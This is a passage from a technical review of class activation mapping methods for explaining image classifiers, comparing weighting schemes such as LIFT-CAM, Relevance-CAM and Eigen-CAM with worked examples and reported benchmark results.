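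An Opti-CAM weight therefore has no meaning for an individual channel on its own. If two channels have identical maps, weight can shift from one to the other without changing the mask or the score, so the search does not favour the channel that the head uses. The method also looks for the mask that produces the highest score, which may not resemble the evidence behind the original score. On ResNet-50, the masked photograph received a higher class probability than the full one for 92.8% of images, compared with 56.7% for Score-CAM and 44.4% for Grad-CAM. In the slides *Visual interpretability*, Sicre (2023), one of Opti-CAM's creators, compares the search to the optimisation that produces adversarial examples and notes that measures such as this percentage are aligned with Opti-CAM's own objective.

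Opti-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on the same ResNet-50 in the insertion and deletion tests, which are not aligned with Opti-CAM's objective. It scored 62.0 against 66.3 on insertion (higher is better) and 19.7 against 14.7 on deletion (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues argue that these tests favour small, compact maps. They may be right, but Opti-CAM still has a clear lead only on tests that closely resemble what it optimises.

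### Showing a region and hiding it: Poly-CAM

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, argue that an important region should raise the class probability when shown and lower it when hidden. They make a mask from each channel as Score-CAM does, but they also use its reverse, which hides the places where the channel is active. If P is the probability for the whole photograph, P_show for the visible region alone and P_hide for everything else, their three possible weights are

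- *increase*: P_show
- *decrease*: ReLU(P − P_hide)
- *variation*: ReLU(P + P_show − P_hide)

Suppose a network gives a photograph of two dogs a probability of 0.9 for "dog". Showing only the left dog gives 0.8, and hiding it gives 0.85 because the right dog is still visible, so the increase is 0.8 but the decrease is only 0.05. In a photograph of a single dog whose head and body the network needs together, showing only the head might give 0.1 and hiding it 0.2, so the increase is 0.1 and the decrease is 0.7. A user who sees only the increase or only the decrease would misjudge one of the photographs. The variation is 0.85 for the left dog and 0.8 for the head, so it is high for both regions but does not distinguish the two situations.

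Like Score-CAM's weights, these weights measure the importance of the image regions where a channel is active. A channel that the head ignores therefore still gets a high weight if it is active on a dog that other channels detect.

Poly-CAM also produces sharper maps by using several layers. It enlarges the coarse map of the last convolutional layer to the grid of an earlier layer. It then divides each block of the earlier layer's weighted map by the block's average, and multiplies the two maps. The coarse map thus determines how bright each area is, while the finer map mainly determines how that brightness is distributed within the area.

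### Inputs that the network never saw in training

All these tests measure how a network behaves on inputs that differ from its training data. When Ablation-CAM sets a channel to zero, the head may receive a combination of activations that no photograph produces, such as strong responses to a dog's ears, nose and legs with none to its fur. This doesn't matter for a linear head, which applies the same weights to every input, but a nonlinear head may react to the odd combination itself. The drop in the score then reflects both this reaction and the loss of the channel's evidence.

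The result also depends on the reference value, which need not be zero. If channel 2 in the example had an average of 2 over a dataset, replacing its activation of 3 with this average would lower the score by 0.5 instead of 1.5. An average is often a more typical value than zero, but a map with that value at every position may not be typical. The test then measures the effect of the channel's above-average activation rather than of the whole channel.

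Masked photographs also look unlike anything in the training set, which makes results from them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues showed VGG-16 only the rectangle containing the object, and the probability of the class fell by an average of 67.2%. When they showed only the background, it fell by 44.0%. They take this as evidence that networks rely on context as well as on the object. But the experiment can't separate the effect of losing the context from the effect of the artificial frame left by the mask. Every Score-CAM weight is ambiguous in the same way, because it is also computed from a masked image.

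Score-CAM's masks fade gradually because they come from enlarged activation maps, and Wang and colleagues preferred this smoothness to masks of zeros and ones. *Group-CAM* (2021) fills the hidden parts with a blurred copy of the photograph, then subtracts the score of the fully blurred photograph. This keeps the colours and rough shapes plausible, but a blurred dog may still contain evidence for "dog", so the test measures what the sharp details add.

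Englebert and colleagues use blurred images in the insertion and deletion tests for the same reason, but warn that even these are likely to lie outside the range of natural images. They conclude that looking at the maps remains the "golden standard" for comparing methods. Looking at a heat map lets a person judge whether it is plausible, but doesn't show which channels the head used.

### One run per channel

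Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass per photograph. Score-CAM needs a forward pass for every channel, which means 512 extra runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Poly-CAM's variation weights require two runs per channel, and on VGG-16 the method uses five layers with 1,472 channels in total, so one heat map takes nearly 3,000 runs. These runs are independent, so they can be processed in batches, but batching doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

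Ablation-CAM takes less compute than Score-CAM because the layers up to the target layer need to run only once. If the head consists of pooling and a linear layer, Ablation-CAM needs no further runs, since the drop in the class score from removing a channel equals that channel's contribution. Opti-CAM's compute depends on the number of optimisation steps, not the number of channels, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

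Grouping the channels reduces the number of times the network must run on masked images. Group-CAM splits the channels into a small number of groups, merges each group's maps using Grad-CAM's weights, and tests one mask per group, so it relies on gradients again. Feng and colleagues object that it forms these groups without regard to what the channels detect. Their Cluster-CAM groups the activation maps by similarity, averages each cluster and runs the network once per cluster. It keeps only the cluster map with the highest class score and subtracts a fraction of the one with the lowest. In a photograph of an elkhound and a spaniel, the highest-scoring map for "elkhound" covered both dogs and the lowest-scoring map covered only the spaniel, so the subtraction left the elkhound. This restores the negative weights that Score-CAM lacks, but the explanation leaves out every cluster between the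 highest and lowest scores.

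## A channel's share of the score: Shapley values and relevance propagation

The removal test gives two duplicate fur detectors a weight of zero each, because removing either one leaves the score unchanged. When the head needs both detectors, the same test credits each with the whole score. Dividing the score among the channels keeps the total credit from being too high or too low, because the shares must add up to the score. LIFT-CAM bases its shares on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Relevance-CAM uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Both methods use the shares as channel weights, which causes another problem.

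### Dividing the credit between two channels

Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in the early 1950s for players who earn something together and have to divide it. Here the players are the channels, and the class score is what gets divided. Suppose we switch all the channels off, then switch them on one at a time and credit each with the change in the score when it comes on. This change depends on the order, so we repeat the procedure for every possible order. A channel's Shapley value is its average credit across all the orders.

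The two fur detectors show how this works. Both have an activation of 2, and the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂) if either is enough, or ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 3) if the head needs both. Each cell gives the credit for detector 1, then for detector 2:

| Head | Detector 1 comes on first | Detector 2 comes on first | Shapley values | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
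| Both are needed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Each detector gets half the credit in both cases. This is a sensible division of the score, but only the removal effect shows whether the network could do without one of the detectors.

For n channels, the general formula is

φ_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

S runs over all sets of channels that don't include k, |S| is the number of channels in S, and v(S) is the score with only those channels on. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the channels in S come before k.

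Cai lists four axioms that together single out this formula:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the score with all players present minus the score with none.
- *Symmetry*: two players that always have the same effect get the same share.
- *Dummy player*: a player that never changes the score gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the score is a weighted sum of two other scores, so are the shares.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four, given a choice of players, quantity to divide and reference value for an absent player. The softmax shift, for example, still changes the result. If we add 1 to every class's readout weight on channel 4 in the four-channel example, the probabilities stay the same, but the score becomes 7 and channel 4's share of it becomes 4.

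With a linear head, switching on channel k adds its readout weight times its pooled activation, whatever the order. The Shapley values in the four-channel example are therefore the contributions we already know: 2, 1.5, −0.5 and 0. With a nonlinear head, an exact calculation would need the score for every set of channels, and the 512 channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer form more than 10¹⁵⁴ sets.

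### LIFT-CAM

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, object that most earlier methods choose their channel weights by rules of thumb. They start from a simple linear model of how the score depends on which channels are on:

g(a′) = α₀ + Σ_k α_k · a′_k

Here a′_k is 1 if channel k keeps its activation map and 0 if the map is set to all zeros, and α₀ is the score with every channel off. Jung and Oh set each α_k to the Shapley value of channel k and use it as that channel's weight in the common formula. They choose zero as the reference value because a map of zeros adds nothing to the heat map.

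LIFT-CAM estimates the Shapley values quickly using DeepLIFT, a method described in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the actual input with those on a reference input and traces the difference in the score back to its sources. At a ReLU, the version in LIFT-CAM replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

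This solves the earlier saturation example, where the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a) and the activation a is 2. As a rises from 0 to 2, the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore 0.5, and the activation of 2 gets a credit of 1, which equals the drop in the score when a is set to 0. The gradient at a = 2 is zero, so weighting by the gradient would give no credit. With two duplicate detectors, the input falls from 1 to −3 and the ratio is 0.25, so each detector gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

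DeepLIFT's values don't always match the Shapley values exactly. Suppose the duplicates have activations of 3 and 1. Either alone still produces the full score, so their Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5. DeepLIFT divides the same total in proportion to the activations, giving them 0.75 and 0.25. Jung and Oh note that such errors tend to accumulate over many nonlinear layers. They argue that this matters little for class activation maps, since few nonlinear layers follow the last convolutional layer in VGG and none do in ResNet. They also prove that LIFT-CAM's weights equal the Shapley values when the head is linear.

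One backward pass gives a contribution for every activation in the target layer. LIFT-CAM adds up the contributions from all positions in a channel to get that channel's weight. The channel weights then add up to the class score minus the score with the whole layer set to zero.

Sharing also means that a channel's credit shrinks when other channels duplicate it. *Not Just a Black Box* gives the example of two inputs that feed a sigmoid, a function that levels off at 1. An input of 100 gets 0.5 when the other input is zero, but only 0.25 when the other is also 100. The paper recommends explaining the sum before the sigmoid, where the first input gets 100 in both cases. LIFT-CAM explains the score before softmax, but units inside the head can still level off. If ten identical channels detect fur and any one would be enough, each gets a tenth of the credit. This doesn't distort a heat map, because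 the ten equal maps are added together. But in a ranking of channels, each fur channel might fall below a channel that is the only one to detect a less important pattern.

### Ablation-CAM as an estimate of the Shapley value

The removal effect is the change in the score when the channel is switched on last, which is one of the changes that the Shapley value averages. Jung and Oh therefore reinterpret Ablation-CAM as a rougher estimate of the Shapley value. Ablation-CAM's weights don't generally add up to the score, and it needs one run of the head per channel, while LIFT-CAM needs a single backward pass. With a linear head, the order makes no difference, so the removal effect equals the Shapley value, and Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM produce the same heat map whenever the score is positive.

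To measure the accuracy of both estimates on VGG-16, Jung and Oh averaged the changes over 10,000 random orders of the channels and treated the result as the true Shapley values. They computed the cosine similarity between these values and each method's weights, which is 1 if they are proportional. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the average similarity was 0.980 for LIFT-CAM, 0.972 for Ablation-CAM, 0.489 for Grad-CAM, 0.406 for XGrad-CAM and 0.195 for Score-CAM. LIFT-CAM also scored higher than Ablation-CAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC (0.918 against 0.888) and COCO (0.924 against 0.908).

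Ablation-CAM's high figures suggest that duplicate channels rarely distort the removal test badly in this layer, at least for the channels with the largest weights. This fits FD-CAM's small gain from switching off similar channels together.

The low figures for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are harder to interpret, because their weights are rates per unit of activation, whereas a Shapley value includes how active the channel was. In the four-channel example, the readout weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.90 with the Shapley values, even though they produce the exact heat map. A low similarity therefore doesn't show that a method estimated its own quantity badly.

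### How well LIFT-CAM did

Jung and Oh then tested the heat maps on 1,000 images from each dataset, again with VGG-16. The table gives the average percentage drop in class probability when only the highlighted part of the image remains. It also gives the insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet.

| Method | Drop, ImageNet | Drop, VOC | Drop, COCO | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
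|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.73 | 30.74 | 0.4427 | 0.0891 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.53 | 17.20 | 20.87 | 0.4350 | 0.0969 |
| XGrad-CAM | 31.36 | 30.04 | 29.92 | 0.4457 | 0.0883 |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 | 17.49 | 23.66 | 0.4345 | 0.1002 |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 25.49 | 23.99 | 0.4685 | 0.0873 |
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 17.15 | 18.65 | 0.4712 | 0.0866 |

LIFT-CAM had the best result in every column, though its lead over Ablation-CAM was tiny in the insertion and deletion tests. Jung and Oh added those two tests because the average drop tends to favour maps with large values. LIFT-CAM also placed 52.4% of its maps' brightness inside the object's bounding box, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Its average drop on a network that answers questions about pictures was 14.1%, compared with 16.7% for Grad-CAM.

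The experiments give weaker support to the idea that maps improve as their weights approach the Shapley values. Weights averaged over 100 random orders did better than weights from a single order, reducing the average drop on VOC from 22.9% to 16.7%. But Grad-CAM++ practically tied with LIFT-CAM on VOC, although its weights had a similarity of only 0.329 to the Shapley values. On ImageNet, weights from a single random order gave an average drop of 28.2%, which is better than LIFT-CAM's 29.2%.

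### Relevance-CAM

LRP divides the score by a different procedure. It starts with the class score at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each step, a unit passes its LRP score on to its inputs in proportion to what each one supplied. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) gives the basic rule as

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i z_ij ) · R_j

Here z_ij is the activation of unit i times the weight connecting it to unit j in the next layer. Each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the total should stay roughly equal to the class score.

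In the four-channel example, channel 1 contributes 2 of the total score of 3, so its LRP score is 2. The other channels get 1.5, −0.5 and 0, as with the Shapley value. In networks with ReLUs, LRP with the basic rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input, so it would also give the saturated fur detector a score of 0. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites this equivalence with gradient times input as a reason to question LRP's usefulness.

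*Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant of LRP that counts only positive connection weights. This variant distinguishes poorly between classes, so the method changes the starting values. The class being explained starts with its score, and each other class starts with the negative of that score divided by the number of other classes. The method passes these values back to the target layer, adds up each channel's LRP scores over all positions, and uses the sums as channel weights.

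Lee and colleagues describe each weight as the channel's contribution to the class score. That can't be quite right, because the starting values cancel and the weights add up to zero. In the four-channel example, with "dog" as the class and "cat" as its only rival, "dog" starts with 3 and "cat" with −3, although the actual score for "cat" is 2.

| Channel | From "dog" | From "cat" | Relevance-CAM weight | Contribution to "dog" minus contribution to "cat" |
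|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.29 | −2.25 | −0.96 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 2 contributes equally to both animals' scores, yet Relevance-CAM counts it as evidence against "dog". The weights compare the classes but don't exactly divide the difference between their scores among the channels.

Relevance-CAM helps most in shallower layers, where Lee and colleagues argue that gradients become too noisy to select the right channels. They tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the half of the pixels that each map ranked highest. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the average drop was 21.5% for Relevance-CAM and 23.1% for Grad-CAM. Two stages earlier, it was 39.0% for Relevance-CAM, 56.6% for Score-CAM and 74.9% for Grad-CAM. The gain was smaller on VGG-16, where the drop at the third pooling layer was 72.3%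 for Relevance-CAM and 85.4% for Grad-CAM.

Lee and colleagues conclude that even shallow layers of ResNet-50 detect class-specific features. In one photograph, the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" separated the two animals as early as the first stage. They reason that no choice of channel weights could separate them if the channels responded only to general edges and textures. But the animals differ in texture, so a positive weight on a channel for stripes and a negative weight on a channel for plain grey would separate them, even if both channels also responded to shirts and walls. The maps show only that the activations of these layers are enough to tell the animals apart in that photograph.

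### Positions as players

The players don't have to be channels. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Shap-CAM*, treat each position of the grid as a player that brings along the activations of all channels at that position. They divide the class probability among the positions, and the resulting Shapley values are themselves the heat map. This method has no channel weights at all. (Despite the name, it isn't the sampling procedure with channels as players, which Jung and Oh call SHAP-CAM.)

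An absent position takes the average value of the feature map instead of zero. With a head that pools, replacing every position with its channel's mean would leave the pooled activations and the score unchanged, so the shares would add up to zero. The problem is less severe for VGG-16, which Zheng and colleagues used, because its head does not treat all positions alike.

They estimate the shares from 10,000 random orders, which takes almost two million runs of the head per image on a 14 × 14 grid. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average drop was 28.0%. The figures for Score-CAM and Grad-CAM (31.5% and 47.8%) match those in the original Score-CAM paper, so they may come from there and refer to a different random selection of images. The gain in locating objects was very small, with 40.5% of the brightness inside the bounding box, against 40.0% for Grad-CAM.

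Cai also treats positions as players but replaces the sampling with a formula. The simplest version assumes that the score changes linearly as positions come on, at the rate given by the gradient. Each position then adds the same amount in every order, and its Shapley value is

φ(x, y) = Σ_k g_k(x, y) · A_k(x, y)

This is HiResCAM's map before the ReLU. Cai therefore says that HiResCAM has the "game-theoretic property". He says that Grad-CAM instead has the "content reserved" property, because multiplying each activation map by a single averaged gradient keeps the map's shape. If the target layer comes directly before global average pooling, all gradients within a channel are equal, so both methods have both properties.

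These results provide a weaker foundation than the names suggest. The content reserved property describes Grad-CAM's averaging step, so it can't justify that step, and it is not one of Shapley's axioms. HiResCAM's values are Shapley values only of the linear approximation. For the saturated fur detector, that approximation predicts no change, and the map assigns the detector nothing.

### What the second-order term adds

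ShapleyCAM, Cai's own method, improves on the linear approximation by including second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. They form a large table called the Hessian matrix, H. If X is the list of all activations in the target layer, the gradients are replaced by

gradient − ½ · H · X

In a simple example, the score is the product of the activations at two positions. If the activations are 2 and 3, the score is 6, and the gradient is 3 at the first position and 2 at the second. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives 6 for each position and 12 in total. This is twice the score because each gradient is computed with the other activation at its full value. The second-order term halves the gradients to 1.5 and 1, so each position gets 3, its exact Shapley value.

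However, if the head uses ReLUs and the method explains the class score, all second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the correction disappears. ShapleyCAM avoids this by explaining ReST, which includes the logarithm of the class probability. With a ReLU head, the correction then reflects only how the softmax weighs the class scores against each other. It still doesn't account for the ReLUs, so it can't detect the saturated channel.

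The measured gains are correspondingly small. At the layer before pooling in ResNet-18, Cai found an average drop of 18.71% for ShapleyCAM and 18.73% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, the extra backward pass raised the time for all 50,000 validation images from 30 to 40 minutes.

The correction made more difference in Swin Transformers when a large part of the last transformer block lay between the target layer and the score. There it lowered the average drop by 9 to 22 percentage points, depending on model size. But Grad-CAM had done so badly at this layer that ShapleyCAM still only reached about the level of random channel weights. In Swin-S, the average drop was 82.0% for Grad-CAM, 64.8% for ShapleyCAM and 66.3% for random weights.

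### Counting activation twice

LIFT-CAM has a more basic problem than the accuracy of its estimates. Its linear model multiplies each α_k by a′_k, which is 1 when the channel is on, and adds the products to get the score. The heat map instead multiplies α_k by the activation map A_k, even though α_k already includes the channel's activation.

With a linear head, the share is w_k · F_k, the readout weight times the pooled activation. The heat map before the ReLU is then

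Σ_k w_k · F_k · A_k(x, y)

The map's average over all positions is Σ_k w_k · F_k², whereas the class score is Σ_k w_k · F_k. Doubling a channel's activation everywhere therefore doubles its contribution to the score but quadruples its contribution to the map.

In the four-channel example, the shares 2, 1.5, −0.5 and 0 produce the map in the third column:

| Position | Exact map (readout weights) | Map with shares as weights | Same shares, channel 2 rescaled |
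|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 9.5 | 12.5 | 9.125 |
| Top right | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| Bottom left | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| Bottom right | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.125 |

The bottom right position, where the channels together lower the score, now looks like evidence for the class. Channel 2 is equally active everywhere and supplies half of the score, but it accounts for 72% of the map's total. After normalisation, the top right position has a brightness of 0.36 instead of 0.16.

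The last column shows the map after the earlier rescaling of channel 2, which divides its activations by four and multiplies its readout weights by four. Channel 2's share is still 1.5, but its activation map now holds 0.75 instead of 3, so the heat map's brightness at the top right falls from 0.36 to 0.12. The rescaling changes neither the class scores nor the exact map. A map that uses shares as weights therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units inside the network.

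The same derivation applies to Ablation-CAM with a linear head, since its weights are proportional to the channels' shares of the score. Relevance-CAM also multiplies by the activation twice, because its LRP scores already include the activation. Lee and colleagues adopted LRP partly because Grad-CAM's weights measure sensitivity and ignore how active a channel is. But Grad-CAM accounts for the activation when it multiplies each weight by the channel's activation map. HiResCAM, Shap-CAM and ShapleyCAM don't multiply by the activation twice.

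The main literature on these methods pays little attention to the repeated multiplication. Eshghi and colleagues don't mention it. They list LIFT-CAM's remaining gaps as its dependence on reference values and its approximation error, and Relevance-CAM's as the choice of propagation rules. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) displays the contributions of selected channels by following gradients from the class output through the channels to the pixels and multiplying by the pixel values, so it never multiplies a share by an activation map.

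The best defence of LIFT-CAM is that its weights measure something reasonable, namely how much each channel contributed to the score. The heat map then shows where the channels that contributed most are active, which can be useful even if its values don't divide up the score. If all channels have similar pooled activations, the extra factor is nearly the same for each and normalisation removes it. In Jung and Oh's tests, both LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM beat XGrad-CAM in every column of the table. The extra factor may even help by suppressing weakly active channels that add clutter.

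Those tests can't settle the matter, because LIFT-CAM differs from XGrad-CAM in two ways. It replaces gradients with DeepLIFT's ratios, and it counts activation twice. Dividing each LIFT-CAM weight by the sum of the channel's activations before making the map would separate the two effects. XGrad-CAM already does this with shares that it estimates from gradients. The corrected map would sum to the class score minus the score with all channels off, and with a linear head it would match the original class activation map.

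An even simpler correction would skip the channel weights. DeepLIFT computes a separate contribution for every activation, and LIFT-CAM sums these over the positions in each channel. Summing them over the channels at each position instead would produce a heat map with the same correct total, without applying one weight to a whole activation map.

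## Activation level and relevance: does a strongly active channel matter?

LIFT-CAM and Relevance-CAM combine a channel's activation with its effect on the head's output. Some other methods use activation alone, so they need only a forward pass. However, strong activation doesn't show that a channel supports the class. The channel has presumably detected something in the photograph, but that feature may have no effect on the class score, or may lower it.

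### Three claims about one channel

"Highly active" can mean that a channel is more active than the other channels in its layer, or more active than it usually is. Both differ from the claim that the network uses the channel for the class in question. To distinguish the three claims in the four-channel example, we need each channel's average pooled activation over a dataset. Suppose these averages are 0.2, 3, 0.5 and 1.

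| Channel | Pooled activation | Dataset average | Difference | Readout weight | Contribution from zero | Contribution from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 4 is the most active of the four and the furthest above its own average, but it contributes nothing because its readout weight is zero. Channel 1 makes the largest contribution with a quarter of channel 4's activation. Channel 2 is more active than channel 1, but no more active than usual.

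Comparing activations between channels has the same weakness as comparing readout weights, since both depend on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying channel 1's filter and added constant by ten and dividing its readout weights by ten raises its pooled activation from 1 to 10. This makes it the most active channel but leaves every class score unchanged.

Comparing a channel with its own average doesn't fully solve this problem. The rescaling moves channel 1 from 0.8 to 8 above its average, which puts it further above average than channel 4. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of a channel's activation to its average, which is five for channel 1 and four for channel 4. But this ratio contains no information about the head, so channel 4 could be at a hundred times its average without affecting the score for "dog".

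### Zero or the average as the reference value

In the last two columns of the table, channel 2 contributes 1.5 when measured from zero and nothing when measured from its average. The figures differ because they use different baselines, and both are correct.

Measuring from zero shows how much of the score comes from the channel's response, and the contributions add up to the whole score of 3. Measuring from the average shows how much the channel helps explain why this photograph scores differently from others. With a linear head, the average score for "dog" over the dataset is the score of the average activations, 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.4. The contributions in the last column add up to 1.6, the amount by which this photograph's score exceeds that average.

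The case for measuring from the average is clearest if channel 2 has the value 3 in every photograph. We could then delete the channel and add the constant 1.5 to the score for "dog", with a matching constant for every other class, and no prediction would change. Crediting the channel with half of the score would reflect only where the network stores that constant. But if the channel varies and happens to be at its average here, the network may well depend on it for other photographs. A contribution of zero relative to the average therefore doesn't show that the channel is unimportant beyond this image.

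The average also depends on the dataset. Suppose channel 1 averages 0.2 over all photographs but 1.2 over photographs of dogs. The channel then raises the score for "dog" by 1.6 relative to the average photograph, but lowers it by 0.4 relative to the average dog photograph, because this dog shows less of the pattern. The second figure would mislead someone who wants to know why the network chose "dog", since an average over dogs already includes whatever dogs have in common.

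An inactive channel can't contribute anything when the reference value is zero, but it can when the reference value is the channel's average. If channel 3 were inactive in this photograph, its contribution measured from its average would be −1 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.5, because the photograph would lack some of the usual evidence against "dog".

The choice of reference value matters less for the heat map. If we subtract each channel's average from its activation map before applying the readout weights, the rows of the heat map change from (9.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −0.5) to (8.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −1.9), a drop of 1.4 at every position. With a linear head, the reference value therefore changes the ranking of the channels but only shifts the heat map up or down, which affects which positions the final ReLU sets to zero.

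### Zero and mean ablation

With a nonlinear head, one has to insert the reference value and run the head again. Researchers call this zero ablation or mean ablation, depending on the value. Ablation-CAM normally inserts zeros, but *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that averages are also possible.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a network's performance. The first is deletion, where the network loses the information about the input that the component carried. Only this harm measures the component's importance. The second is spoofing, where the new value misleads the later layers. It may make the input look like a different one, or it may contradict the remaining components so badly that the later layers enter a state that never occurred in training.

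They therefore propose a third choice, optimal ablation, which replaces the component's value with the constant that harms performance least on average over a set of inputs. Every constant removes all information about the particular input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

They tested this on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their definition, at least eight ninths of the damage from zero ablation was therefore spoofing. They also compared how each method ranked the components with the ranking from a more careful intervention, which replaces a component's values with those it takes when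 the sentence contains different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a likely reason why replacing a component's output with zeros works so badly in transformers. All components of a transformer read from and write to a common stream of numbers. Later components depend on that stream having typical values, so zeroing one component's output can push them into unusual states even if that component had nothing to do with the task.

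Convolutional networks can behave the other way round. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports an experiment that switched off more and more channels in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Replacing the channels' maps with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with their averages over the training set.

The ReLU may explain this. Zero is an ordinary output for a ReLU channel, and it means that the channel has found nothing. Suppose that a fur detector has an activation of 0 in nine photographs out of ten and 10 in the tenth, so that its average is 1. With a readout weight of 1, replacing its activation with 0 leaves nine scores unchanged and lowers one by 10, an average change of 1. Replacing it with the average raises nine scores by 1 and lowers one by 9, an average change of 1.8. The value 1 never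 occurs in any photograph, and it adds a faint trace of fur to all those without any. (If one squares the changes before averaging them, the average is always the best constant for a linear head, so the result also depends on how one counts damage.)

The evidence from language models is therefore a poor reason to stop setting channels to zero when measuring their importance for class activation maps. Optimal ablation isn't a ready alternative either, because it measures importance over many inputs. For a single photograph, the constant that does the least damage is the channel's current activation, and inserting it would give every channel an importance of zero.

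### A heat map without a class: Eigen-CAM

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, compute a heat map from the activations alone. They apply a singular value decomposition to the activations of the last convolutional layer, as SVD-Fusion CAM does to the gradients, and keep only the strongest pattern. The pattern includes a list of channel weights, v, and the heat map is

heat map(x, y) = Σ_k v_k · A_k(x, y)

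This is the common formula without the ReLU, and its weights depend on the photograph but not on the class or the head. A channel gets a high weight if it is strongly active, especially where other channels are also strongly active.

In the four-channel example, the weights are 0.03, 0.39, 0.12 and 0.91. Channel 4 dominates because its activations are the largest. The rows of the heat map are (1.31, 1.17) and (8.47, 8.70), so the brightest position is the bottom right, where the channels together lower the score for "dog". The top left, which supplies most of that score, is almost dark. The network would get the same map for "cat", or for any other class. (Principal component analysis, from which the method takes its name, usually subtracts each channel's mean first. That would remove channel 2, which is equally active everywhere, but channel 4 would still dominate.)

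Bany Muhammad and Yeasin justify the method by assuming that training preserves relevant features and smooths out the rest, so whatever is prominent in the last layer should be relevant. This is plausible for features that no class needs, but the last layer of an ImageNet network serves a thousand classes, and a feature can be essential for one of them and useless for another. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the cat channels may be just as active as the dog channels.

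The Eigen-CAM paper reports much better object localisation than earlier methods, but its comparison with Grad-CAM gives no good reason to think that Eigen-CAM draws better boxes. On VGG-16, the error was 47.67% for Eigen-CAM and 56.51% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's figure counts misclassified images as errors, while Eigen-CAM's counts only wrong boxes because the method doesn't use the predicted class. Among correctly classified images, Grad-CAM's boxes were wrong for only about 38%, though those images may be easier than average. On ResNet-101, the original class activation mapping had a lower error than Eigen-CAM even with misclassifications counted against it, 48.34% against 55.26%.

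In another example from Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, VGG-16 classified a photograph as a dogsled with a probability of 0.543 and as a collie with 0.133. Eigen-CAM marked the collie, which they count as a success. The map is useful for finding the dog, but it doesn't explain why the network chose "dogsled".

They also added adversarial noise to two photographs, which made VGG-16 misclassify them. The Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost the same while the Grad-CAM maps changed, from which they infer that the noise mainly affects the fully connected layers. But the noise doesn't alter those layers' weights, and their only input is the convolutional activations, so the activations must have changed in a way that affected the prediction. The Eigen-CAM maps barely reflected that change, probably because it was small compared with the strongest pattern in the activations. Eigen-CAM's insensitivity to the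 fully connected layers also fits its result on the network whose predictions could not depend on the bottom of the image, where its maps did no better than a uniform one.

### Ranking channels by activation: Summit

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses activation to find the important channels for a whole class. It is an interactive tool that summarises how InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds to the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. For each image, it records the maximum of each channel's activation map in a layer. It then marks channels from the strongest down until their maxima add up to 3% of the layer's total. A channel's importance for a class is the number of images of that class in which it was marked.

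They prefer the maximum to the mean because a small object can produce a high peak but a low average. In the four-channel example, the maxima are 4, 3, 2 and 8, so channel 4 ranks first again.

This ranking compares channels with one another, not with their own averages. A channel that is strongly active on every photograph would therefore rank near the top for every class. Multiplying a channel's filter by ten would also raise its rank without changing the network's predictions.

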